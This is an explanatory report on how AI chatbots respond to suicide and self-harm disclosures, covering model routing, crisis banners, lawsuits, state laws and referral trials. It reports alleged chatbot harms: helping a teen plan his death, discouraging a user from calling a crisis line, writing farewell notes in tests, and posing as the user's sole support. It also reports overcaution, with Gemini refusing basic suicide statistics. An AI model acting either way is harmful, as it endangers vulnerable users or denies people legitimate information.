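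By the end of the month, a much wider range of messages triggered a switch. In a statement that Willison reproduced, Nick Turley said ChatGPT switched to either a reasoning model or GPT-5 for "sensitive and emotional topics". ChatGPT would name the active model if the user asked. The Decoder reports that users had also identified a variant called "gpt-5-chat-safety".

Far more people write about something emotional than about suicide. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Suicidal messages are so rare that if a router looked only for them and caught 90%, it could wrongly flag at most about one in 2,200 other messages for half of its switches to be correct.

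A needless switch does less harm than a needless template because the user still gets an answer. In the made-up example in the first section, the generated answer did 50 units of harm in an emergency. If a switch halves that harm and causes 0.2 units of annoyance to a user who isn't in danger, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of an emergency is above 0.8%, compared with 4.8% for the template. If the annoyance is 1 unit, the threshold rises to 3.8% and most of the advantage over the template disappears.

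### What OpenAI's compliance figures measure

OpenAI tested its models on more than 1,000 conversations about suicide and self-harm. Its automated scoring rated 91% of the newer GPT-5's replies as compliant with the company's guidelines, compared with 77% for the previous version. OpenAI chose these conversations because models tend to fail on them, so neither figure is the compliance rate in ordinary use. The company estimates that non-compliant replies fell by 65% in real traffic, but it doesn't give the rate before or after.

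These results don't isolate the effect of switching. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025), the 77% is for the 15 August version of GPT-5 and the 91% is for the update deployed on 3 October. The 65% covers a period in which OpenAI introduced both the better model and other safeguards.

A comparison with GPT-4o, an older model that many users preferred, comes closer to measuring the benefit of a switch. Clinicians reviewed 630 responses to difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm and found 52% fewer undesired answers from the new GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. For users who had chosen GPT-4o, being switched to GPT-5 in such conversations might have reduced undesired answers by about as much. But the clinicians in OpenAI's reviews agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, and users who already had the new GPT-5 would have gained less from a switch, or nothing.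 OpenAI could measure the benefit directly by having both the chosen model and the replacement answer the same flagged messages.

### Objections to being switched

Many paying subscribers were furious about the switching. Nield reports in *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* that they couldn't turn it off and often couldn't tell when it happened. OpenAI's later question session on Reddit about GPT-5.1 drew more than 1,200 comments, most of them critical. According to The Decoder, users described switches after complaining about work, making an emotional remark with no suicidal meaning, or writing a violent scene for a fantasy game. Some who used ChatGPT to cope with stress said the stricter safeguards had made it harder to rely on.

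These complaints can't show how often the router was wrong. The people who post in OpenAI's forum are unusually heavy users, and people helped by a switch have little reason to post about it there. But the complaints do suggest a harm that a test of single replies would miss. Someone who has confided in one model for months may get a colder reply when they disclose something painful, and may learn to avoid the words that trigger a switch, which would leave the router with less to detect.

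Letting users turn off model switching would solve the problem for most of the people who complained, but users in danger may also dislike the stricter model, and they would lose its protection if they turned switching off. Telling users when and why the chatbot switches models seems a better compromise.

The most disputed switches ended because users could no longer choose the models involved. OpenAI announced in its release notes that it would retire GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and several other models from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026.

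### What OpenAI added in 2026

OpenAI's two main announcements about crises in 2026 don't mention switching models. The first, *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), describes a feature that lets an adult user nominate another adult, who has a week to accept. If automated monitoring later detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with that person. Trained reviewers then read the exchange. If they agree that the concern is serious, the contact receives a short message that includes none of the chat but says self-harm came up and asks them to check in.

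The human review should prevent most false alarms from reaching a friend or relative, but it delays the alert. OpenAI aims to finish the review in under an hour, which is slower than Cerebral's specialists usually were. The feature also doesn't help people who never set it up, including those with nobody to nominate. Parents who have linked their account to a teenager's can receive a similar alert.

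The second change lets ChatGPT consider earlier signs of risk in later conversations. A separate model records these signs in short notes, which OpenAI calls safety summaries, and ChatGPT can use the notes for a limited time.

In OpenAI's tests of difficult cases about suicide and self-harm, safe responses improved by 50% in long single conversations and by 39% across separate conversations with GPT-5.5 Instant. These numbers are hard to interpret without the starting rates, because a 50% improvement could be a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%. The notes scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contain mistakes, and a mistaken note could make ChatGPT overcautious in several later conversations.

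### Claude's classifier and banner

In December 2025 Anthropic described a classifier, a small AI model separate from Claude, that scans conversations on Claude.ai for signs of suicidal thinking. When it finds them, a banner offers the user a chat with a trained person, a helpline to call, or other services in their country. Claude's answer stays on the screen.

The classifier is deliberately broad. Anthropic's published crisis protocol also covers people who ask how to help someone else in distress, and fiction in which suicide is a major theme. A banner shown to a novelist therefore isn't necessarily a false alarm by Anthropic's standard, though the novelist may think it is. Anthropic explains in *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude*, a help page for users, that it would rather offer support to someone who doesn't need it than miss someone who does, which is a reasonable choice for a banner.

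After the banner appears, it does not appear again for about two hours. This spares the novelist a notice after every paragraph. But if a user dismisses the banner after an offhand remark and writes an hour later that they have decided to die tonight, it may not reappear, because Anthropic mentions no exception for more serious messages. That user would then see a helpline only if Claude's answer mentioned one, a problem that a permanent notice would avoid.

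The table gives the share of Claude's responses about suicide and self-harm that Anthropic reported as appropriate. Claude answered without the standing instructions it receives on Claude.ai.

| Test | Opus 4.1 | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One message with a clear risk | 97.2% | 98.7% | 98.6% |
| Several turns | 56% | 78% | 86% |
| Taking over a real conversation from an older Claude model | 36% | 73% | 91% |

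The older Opus 4.1 handled single messages almost as well as its successors, but over several turns it responded appropriately in just over half of the scenarios. A company that tested only single messages would have missed this weakness.

Anthropic gives no comparable figures for the share of crises the classifier catches or the share of its banners that are needed. In the Mount Sinai test of ChatGPT Health, the banner appeared erratically even when the generated advice was steady, so a good score for Claude's answers is not evidence that its banner works.

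Since 2026, the banner can also link to a tool for making a safety plan, a short personal list of warning signs, ways of coping and people to contact. The tool, provided by the non-profit Koko, takes about five minutes and doesn't require the user to talk to anyone. It could help a person who won't phone a stranger, though Anthropic advises making the plan at a calmer moment and using a helpline in an immediate crisis.

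Users must be able to reach the helpline they are given. The number 988 works in the United States and Canada, but a user in Britain needs a different service, such as the Samaritans. A template with a single American number would be easier to write but useless to most of the world. Claude.ai selects the helplines in Claude's banner by the user's location, using contacts from ThroughLine, which maintains a directory covering more than 170 countries. OpenAI also shows localized helplines. Language can be a barrier too. The Koko plan is available in nine languages, none of them Indian, so a woman who writes to Claude in Hindi or Assamese would have the same difficulty as the one who received MATRI's English template.

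### Repeated referrals in Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine was 16 when he died by suicide in April 2025. In August his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI in California, alleging that ChatGPT helped him plan his death in the same conversations in which it gave him crisis contacts. Arshad (2025), in *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself*, reports their claim that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages. ChatGPT offered crisis resources after only some of them and never ended the conversation. His parents told reporters that he got past the warnings and that the chatbot did nothing more, The Independent reports. The Washington Post later counted 74 suicide warnings in the chats, as quoted by Currier (2025) on an ethics blog.

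In its November 2025 answer to the court, OpenAI called Adam Raine's death a tragedy but denied responsibility, arguing that the full chat history shows ChatGPT didn't cause it. It said that he had told the chatbot about suicidal thoughts that began several years before he used it, and that ChatGPT had directed him to help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) says this number includes suggestions to talk to people he trusted as well as crisis services, which may be why it is higher than the Post's.

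The two sides therefore agree that ChatGPT referred him to help many times, but they disagree about what else it did and whether OpenAI should have made it do more.

On the day of the lawsuit, OpenAI acknowledged in a post that some of its safeguards might not work in longer conversations, the Los Angeles Times (2025) reported. OpenAI also wrote that its classifier for blocking harmful content sometimes underestimated how serious a message was. In October, the parents alleged that OpenAI had deliberately relaxed its rules on conversations about self-harm to keep users engaged. TIME (2025) reports that this changed their case from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct, for which they would have to prove that the company knew of the risk.

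No court has tested these allegations at trial. California has combined the case with similar ones before one court in San Francisco (Tech Justice Law Project, *Case Update*). There were about two dozen cases by July 2026. *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026) reports that lawyers expected at least 50 and that the litigation could last for years. In August the judge, Ethan Schulman, was still approving the plaintiffs' lead lawyers (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026).

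### Why a referral that changes nothing else may fail

The number of referrals is a poor measure of protection because repeated referrals to the same person aren't independent. Someone who has ignored a helpline message twenty times has probably decided not to call, or no longer notices the message, so the next identical one adds very little. Treating the referrals as independent would overstate the protection. If each had a 5% chance of leading to a call, 100 of them would lead to at least one call 99.4% of the time.

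A referral doesn't remove the harmful part of an answer, such as the farewell notes that some models wrote in Transluce's tests. A crisis banner is therefore a useful addition to an incomplete answer but does little to make a dangerous one safer.

The model's answer can even discourage the user from following the referral. In a separate lawsuit, *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), the plaintiff alleges that her daughter Alice told GPT-4o that she didn't want to call a crisis line. The model allegedly agreed and told her that such lines could "feel downright dangerous". If that is accurate, no wording of a banner could have made up for it, because a chatbot she had come to trust would have been warning her against calling the number in the banner.

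Replacing the answer with a template, or switching models one message at a time, may stop the harmful text only until the user's next message. As with Cliniva's chatbot in Kenya, the software has to record that the crisis is unresolved. It could then keep using the safer model, refuse related requests for the rest of the conversation, or alert a person.

Ending the conversation is the most drastic option. Inflection AI's *Crisis Prevention and Safety Protocol* states that its chatbot, Pi, will interrupt conversations that could encourage suicide or self-harm. Anthropic instead designs Claude to stay supportive while it encourages the user to contact other people. An interruption protects people from a model that is making things worse, but it could leave someone alone in a crisis or send them to a chatbot with fewer safeguards. Neither company has published evidence on which approach is safer.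 The answer may depend on how good the model is and on whether people act on referrals, which Koko has tested in trials.

### What California and New York require

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, and Article 47 of New York's General Business Law, in force since November 2025, regulate companion chatbots.

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Products covered | Chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship | Chatbots that simulate a human relationship in sustained, personal conversations |
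| Required notice | Referral to crisis services, such as a hotline or text line | Referral to crisis services, such as 988 |
| Prescribed wording | None | None |
| Required protocol | Must prevent content about suicide and self-harm | Must take reasonable efforts to detect and address suicidal thoughts and self-harm |
| Publication | Details of the protocol on the company's website | Not required |
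| Regular reports | Yearly, from July 2027 | None |

It isn't clear whether ChatGPT and Claude are companion chatbots under the California Legislature's *CA SB243*. A legislative analysis of the bill contrasts companion chatbots with "general-use models such as ChatGPT". But the bill's definition depends on what a chatbot can do, and many people have relationships with general-purpose chatbots. Anthropic's published protocol follows the statute's terms closely, which suggests that the company would rather comply than argue about the definition.

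Health chatbots are just as hard to classify under these laws. New York's law excludes systems used only for customer service or mainly for research or technical assistance, according to EACCNY. A service like MATRI, which answers questions about pregnancy, doesn't simulate a relationship and would probably fall outside both laws if it operated where they apply. Woebot would be less clear-cut because its makers measured users' bond with it.

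Both crisis duties are also limited to suicide and self-harm. A companion chatbot that told a woman with heavy bleeding to wait until morning would not violate either one. Another New York bill, the State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law*, would prohibit companion chatbots from using features considered unsafe for minors.

### Whether a template would be enough

In New York, a detector and a fixed message might be enough. The law requires a protocol that includes detection and a notification, but it doesn't require the company to withhold the generated answer. New York State Legislature's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) names 988 as an example of a suitable service. The protocol must also make reasonable efforts at "addressing" suicidal thoughts, and the scope of this duty is uncertain. Mondaq notes that the law doesn't define what is reasonable beyond the referral,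 or what counts as an expression of self-harm. Mitrani's *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect* says the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day, so a court may eventually have to decide whether a chatbot meets this duty if it sends a hotline number and then continues a harmful conversation.

California requires more than a referral. The referral must be part of a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm. A template that replaces the model's answer would both provide the referral and prevent such content whenever the router detects the crisis. A banner beside a harmful answer would meet the duty to refer but not, on a plain reading, the duty to prevent. Because every router misses some messages, a company that uses templates would also need a model that responds safely or a check on the model's drafts.

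The company must also publish the protocol and use "evidence-based methods" to measure suicidal thinking. The Daily Journal points out that the law gives no guidance on which methods qualify. A company could perhaps cite a validated questionnaire that clinicians use with patients, but that wouldn't show whether a classifier detects suicidal thinking in a chat about homework.

### What the reports will leave out

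From 1 July 2027, Californian companies must tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals they issued in the previous year. They must also describe their protocols for detecting suicidal thoughts and for preventing their chatbots from discussing suicide with users. The office will post the data online.

The number of referrals doesn't measure how well a detector works. In the hypothetical example below, two chatbots each receive a million messages, of which 500 express suicidal thoughts, the rate OpenAI estimates for ChatGPT.

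| | Crises caught | Crises missed | False alarms | Referrals reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First chatbot | 450 | 50 | 550 | 1,000 |
| Second chatbot | 100 | 400 | 900 | 1,000 |

Two chatbots could file identical reports even if one catches 90% of the crises and the other only 20%. The number of referrals reported also depends on how often a chatbot repeats itself. If the office counts each notice separately, a chatbot that showed the same person a helpline 100 times would report 100 referrals, while one that paused for two hours between notices, as Claude does, would report few in an equally long conversation.

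An earlier version of the bill would also have required companies to report how often they detected suicidal thoughts and how often the chatbot itself brought up suicide, and to submit to regular independent audits, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. Like the count of referrals, the count of detections would have left out the crises that a detector misses. An auditor could have found some of those by reading a sample of conversations that the software hadn't flagged.

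The final law makes it harder for the office to fill the gap later. California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22603* states that the report "shall include only the information" it lists, which doesn't include missed crises or false alarms. New York requires no report. A company may still publish its error rates voluntarily, and clinicians would need to review only a few thousand conversations to estimate false alarms. Counting missed crises would take far more reading, as it would for MATRI, because they are so rare among the messages a detector lets through.

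## Koko's trials: whether people act on a crisis referral

California will collect counts of referrals, but these won't show whether anyone acted on the referrals. Tests such as DistressBench have the same limit, because they credit a reply for naming a crisis service whether or not the user would contact it. Koko, which makes the safety-plan tool linked from Claude's banner, has taken part in two randomized trials of how to word a referral so that more people use it.

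Koko began as an online peer-support service. Users post a short description of something stressful, and other users suggest ways to see it differently. No clinicians take part, and users are anonymous, so when a user seems to be in crisis, Koko can do little except refer them elsewhere.

### The first trial

Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock (2019), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment*, studied people who joined Koko in August and September 2017. Morris co-founded Koko, then a for-profit company. The software assigned each of 39,450 new users to one of two groups when they signed up, before anyone knew who would need a referral. Of these, 29,304 wrote a post, and Koko's crisis detector flagged 1,580 of them.

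The detector used a classifier that scored each post in a fraction of a second. If the classifier's confidence was above 0.95, the software acted on the result. Otherwise, three trained moderators read the post, which took 77 seconds on average. On a separate set of labelled posts, the classifier had a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 0.64, so it missed more than a third of the crises. The trial can't show what happened to people whose crises were missed in this way.

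Koko then asked each flagged user what was wrong. About a third denied being in crisis. Of these, 281 said the software had flagged them by mistake, and 264 said they had written about someone else. Based on the labelled posts, Jaroszewski and colleagues had expected only about 9.5% of the flags to be wrong, but crises were probably rarer in live use. The classifier flagged 5.4% of users. At its measured error rates, about 65% of those flags would be right, which is close to the share of flagged users who acknowledged a crisis. This estimate is rough because the moderators also affected the results and some people wrote several posts.

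The trial included everyone the detector had flagged, since a person who fears a visit from the police may deny being in crisis.

Both groups saw a list of crisis services chosen for their country and problem. The control group then went back to using Koko. The chatbot asked the other group, "Be honest, how likely are you to try the resources I just shared?" The 21.8% who answered "very likely" also went back to using Koko. The rest saw a menu of reasons for not using a crisis service and could choose more than one.

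| Reason | Share of reluctant users who chose it |
|---|---|
| Only wanted someone to chat with | 53.1% |
| Worried that the police would come | 42.5% |
| Felt their thoughts were too intense to share | 30.7% |
| Distrusted professionals | 19.7% |
| Had no phone | 13.7% |

Each choice led to a pre-written message of two or three sentences. For example, someone worried about the police read that crisis lines send emergency services in less than 1% of cases. The team based the choices on 245 earlier users' explanations for avoiding the referrals. It deliberately left out one common explanation, that the person wasn't in danger and could cope alone. No general fact could show whether that was true, and contradicting the person might have put them off.

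Five hours later, Koko asked whether they had tried any of the services. The table includes counts calculated from the published percentages.

| | Referral only | Referral with question and messages |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged users | 805 | 775 |
| Answered the follow-up | 327 | 325 |
| Reported trying a service | 130 | 159 |
| Share of those who answered | 39.8% | 48.9% |
| Share of all flagged users | 16.1% | 20.5% |

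Among people who answered the follow-up, the longer version raised reported use by 9 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 1.5 to 17), or one more person trying a service for every 11 who received the longer version. If nobody who ignored the follow-up tried a service, the figure is one for every 23. Either effect would be large enough to justify including a question and a few sentences.

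### How far to trust the reported use

Nearly 59% of the flagged users did not answer the follow-up. The share was almost the same in both groups, which is reassuring, but the people who didn't answer could still have behaved differently from those who did. The benefit would disappear if the control group's non-responders had used crisis services about 7 percentage points more often than the treatment group's. There is no obvious reason to expect that. The trial is less informative about the people in most danger, who made up 50.6% of those who didn't answer and 45.8% of those who did.

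A bigger problem is that the answers may overstate how much people used the services. Someone who opened a crisis line's website and closed it again could truthfully say that they had tried it. Among people who had told Koko they weren't in crisis, 40.7% of those who answered the follow-up reported trying a service. Jaroszewski and colleagues suggest that some of them had denied a real crisis. That may be right, but people may also have counted minimal effort as trying. The comparison between the groups would still hold if both exaggerated equally. But one group had just discussed with the chatbot whether they would use the services, and may have felt more pressure to say yes.

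The control group received neither the messages nor the question, so the trial also can't separate their effects. Simply asking people whether they will do something may make them more likely to do it. Reading more of the messages wasn't associated with more use, though the trial was too small to test this well.

### Two later tests

Cohen, Dobias and colleagues published the results of the second Koko trial, which ran in August and September 2022, in *Improving Uptake of Mental Health Crisis Resources* (2023). According to Malwarebytes' *"Just awful" experiment points suicidal teens at chatbot* (2023), a summary of press criticism, the participants were 18 to 25 years old and had posted crisis-related words on Discord, Facebook Messenger, Telegram or Tumblr. Koko randomly gave them either a typical crisis response, which told them to call a hotline, or a one-minute "enhanced" response. The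 enhanced response was a single-session intervention, a short self-guided exercise completed in one sitting.

Koko already had a way of reaching such people on Tumblr. *Single-Session Interventions Embedded Within Tumblr* describes a list of more than 1,300 keywords, including disguised spellings such as "sewer-slide". When a user searched for one of them, Tumblr displayed links to crisis lines, and Koko's chatbot sent a direct message inviting the user to type "hi". The list was broad enough to include "depression", a word many people search for when they aren't in crisis.

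Participants in the second trial didn't know they were in an experiment, and Motherboard, Vice's technology site, criticised Koko for this in March 2023. Both groups received some form of crisis response, so the added risk was probably small. Still, people in crisis have good reason to object to being unwitting test subjects, and the criticism may make other services reluctant to run badly needed trials.

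A third test of the idea, which had no control group, was discouraging. Coppersmith, Bentley and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Real-Time Tool for Promoting Crisis Resource Use for Suicide Risk (ResourceBot)*, adapted the messages from the first Koko trial for a phone app. They say the earlier trials raised reported use of crisis services. For two weeks, 74 adults with recent suicidal thoughts answered several short surveys a day. The app sent the ResourceBot, at most once a day, to anyone who rated their intent to kill themselves above 1 out of 10.

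The app sent the message 221 times to 36 people, who opened it and responded 192 times. In the 165 follow-up surveys they completed, nobody reported using a crisis service afterwards. The most common reasons they gave were that a crisis service wouldn't have helped (46%) and that they had handled the problem alone (42%).

The difference from Koko's 48.9% is too large to be due to chance. Some of it must come from differences between the participants. A third of the ResourceBot participants had called a crisis line before, and they rated its helpfulness at 1.1 out of 5 on average. For someone with that experience, the belief that calling won't help isn't a misconception that two sentences can correct. The follow-up also came after an hour, compared with a median of 11 hours at Koko, and the threshold for sending the ResourceBot was low.

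Part of the difference may come from what people count as using a service. The app also had a permanent list of crisis services, and 199 times a participant selected one to read more about it. In the daily surveys, participants reported using any crisis resource only three times, and one of those was group therapy. If Koko's users behaved similarly, many of those who said they had "tried" a service may only have read about it.

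### What the trials imply for the wording of a template

Both Koko trials compared one pre-written reply with another. They provide evidence that a template's content can matter, but not that a generated reply would do better.

A template should probably offer a text service as well as a phone number. ResourceBot users asked 81 times for services they could text and 19 times for services they could call. In both groups of the first Koko trial, about three times as many people reported using a text line as reported using a suicide hotline.

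The fixed reply should also suggest health care providers, family and friends, because people who seek help in a crisis turn to them more often than to the 988 line. In the survey *Mental health crises and help seeking among US adults in 2024*, 53.2% of those who sought help contacted health care providers, 39.8% contacted family or friends, and 17.5% contacted 988.

These findings may not apply to medical emergencies. A pregnant woman who doesn't go to hospital may be worried about transport or lost wages rather than the police. The developers of a service like MATRI would have to ask users for their reasons, as Koko did, before writing replies that address those reasons.

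### Users who felt dismissed, and users who weren't in crisis

A referral can do harm if it makes someone feel turned away. Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues surveyed 53 American adults who had turned to a chatbot in a mental-health crisis, and interviewed 16 clinicians and advocates (*Seeking Late Night Life Lines*, 2025). A third of the users had chosen a chatbot because they feared a person would judge them, and about a quarter because they didn't want to be a burden. Immediately referring these users to a person doesn't address either concern.

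None of the 53 people reported contacting a helpline afterwards, even when the chatbot had repeatedly suggested it. One complained that "it mostly just kept telling me to call a helpline" and went to sleep without calling. Others felt dismissed.

But 60% took some other useful step after the conversation. They used a coping technique the chatbot had suggested (22%), sought professional care (20%) or talked to someone they knew (18%). Ajmani and colleagues conclude that a chatbot should prepare people to accept human help, for instance by asking who they could talk to tomorrow or helping them practise that conversation.

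The idea is sensible, but the survey is weak evidence that helpline referrals fail. Its respondents had chosen to use a chatbot, and 79% were satisfied with the conversation. Only four had turned to the chatbot because of active suicidal thoughts, so a helpline may not have been the obvious next step for many of the others. We also don't know how many received a referral.

There is even less evidence about people who are shown a hotline when they aren't in crisis. In the first Koko trial, these users could press a button to correct the mistake, and any template could easily include such a button. Nobody reported whether the mistake annoyed them or made them ignore later referrals.

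The harm is clearer when a chatbot withholds an answer. This Is Tucson reports on a study in which Google's Gemini was the least likely of the chatbots tested to answer questions about suicide, even about basic statistics. Ryan McBain, one of the researchers, said that Google might have "gone overboard". A student or a bereaved parent who asks how common suicide is needs the number, and the chatbot could add a crisis contact below it.

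### Models that withdraw from the conversation

Generated replies can also make people feel dismissed. In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2026) had 43 therapists and trainees play fictional clients in conversations with OLMo-2-32b, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Each conversation had seven messages, each revealing one more risk factor, such as hopelessness or an earlier suicide attempt. The five clients each revealed the risk factors in a different random order. The therapists put the messages into their own words and recorded whether each reply acknowledged the risk, showed empathy, suggested help and invited the person to keep talking about the problem.

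Of the 829 replies, nearly all showed empathy and advised seeking help, but only 41% named a specific service and 14% invited the person to keep talking. Invitations became rarer as the conversation went on. For a message about past self-harm, the estimated chance of an invitation fell from about 5% on the first turn to 0.8% on the seventh. Clinicians consider this the wrong direction, because someone who reveals more but gets less encouragement to talk may feel abandoned.

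The study can't show that the signs of risk caused the decline, because every message added a risk factor, so risk and conversation length increased together. The model might invite people to continue less often in any long conversation. Conversations with seven harmless messages would have tested this. Judd and colleagues also tested only one model, roughly comparable to GPT-4o mini, and only one person rated each reply.

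*What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) reports on 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots, run in September 2026. The simulated user revealed suicidal thoughts, then refused each suggestion of outside help up to ten times. The first refusal was "No thanks, I'd rather keep talking to you", which is close to the most common reason Koko's users gave.

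Every conversation contained a referral, nearly always in the first reply and to a specific service. After that, the chatbots differed widely, as the five examples in the table show. The first column of figures gives the share of conversations, and the others give shares of the replies that followed a refusal.

| Chatbot | Still referring after ten refusals | Asked what was stopping the user | Asked about safety | Offered to keep talking |
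|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.3% | 2.1% | 2.0% | 0.7% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 26.0% | 1.0% | 97.0% | 97.7% |
| ChatGPT default model | 0% | 0.8% | 98.4% | 100% |
| GLM 5.3 | 0% | 12.2% | 79.9% | 96.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

Gemini 3.7 Flash, much like a fixed template, repeated the referral and offered little else. Claude Opus 5.5 usually dropped the referral after one refusal but kept asking about the user's safety. After the user changed the subject, it raised outside help again in 76% of conversations. Chatbots that stopped referring sooner were more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support. In all five pairs of older and newer versions, the newer one stopped referring sooner.

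The first Koko trial tested asking users what was stopping them from seeking help. Of 8,818 replies that urged the user to seek outside help, only 2% asked this. Developers could add the question to a model's instructions or to a template, and the Koko result is a good reason to try it.

Nepal and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how persistent a chatbot should be. Their simulated user could not get annoyed or change its mind. They also tested the models without the instructions and safety features that companies add to their apps, so ChatGPT might still have shown users a crisis notice after the model itself stopped mentioning one.

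### The case for a short, fixed referral

Supporters of templates can reply that a short, consistent referral is easy to check and can't make up something harmful. One clinician interviewed by Ajmani and colleagues would rather have chatbots offer suitable public resources than "roleplay a therapist". The ResourceBot has 23 screens, so a clinician can read every message in a few minutes. It will never agree with a frightened user that crisis lines are dangerous, which the Carrier family's lawsuit alleges GPT-4o did.

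This argument is strong for the worst replies but weaker for ensuring that people receive a crisis number at all, since all 17 current chatbots provided one without a template. A fixed notice would still help later in the conversation, when many of the chatbots stop providing the number.

The argument also allows a template to contain more than a phone number. Koko's messages responded to what the user had said, and experts could still approve every word in advance. But they cover only the reasons for not calling that someone thought of beforehand. A menu is unlikely to include the reply needed by a user who won't call because the last counsellor hung up on them. A good language model could probably write one, but it is unknown whether that reply would persuade more people than Koko's messages.

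### Outcomes that nobody has measured

None of these studies randomly assigned people in crisis to get either a pre-written or a generated reply and then followed their health. The Koko trials followed real people but tested only pre-written replies, and no real users in crisis took part in the studies of generated replies by Judd, Nepal and their colleagues.

Measuring contact with a crisis service would be a good first step. Each version of the reply could contain its own link or text keyword, so that the crisis line could count arrivals without relying on users' memory. A study would need about 1,450 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 16% to 20%, which is roughly the difference across all flagged users in the first Koko trial.

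More contact wouldn't necessarily mean less harm, because a call can go badly and a person may recover without one. Detecting an effect on suicide attempts would take a far larger trial. Suppose 2% of people in crisis attempt suicide in the following months and a better reply reduces this to 1.6% (both figures are made up). A trial would need about 17,000 people in each group, and researchers would have to find out what happened to nearly all of them.

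Koko's detector flagged 1,580 people in about six weeks, so finding enough participants on a service of that size would take more than two years. On ChatGPT, it could take less than a day. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which amounts to 1.2 million people a week if ChatGPT has 800 million weekly users. OpenAI could avoid repeating Koko's mistake over consent by asking adults to join such a trial before any crisis, much as it already invites them to nominate a trusted contact.
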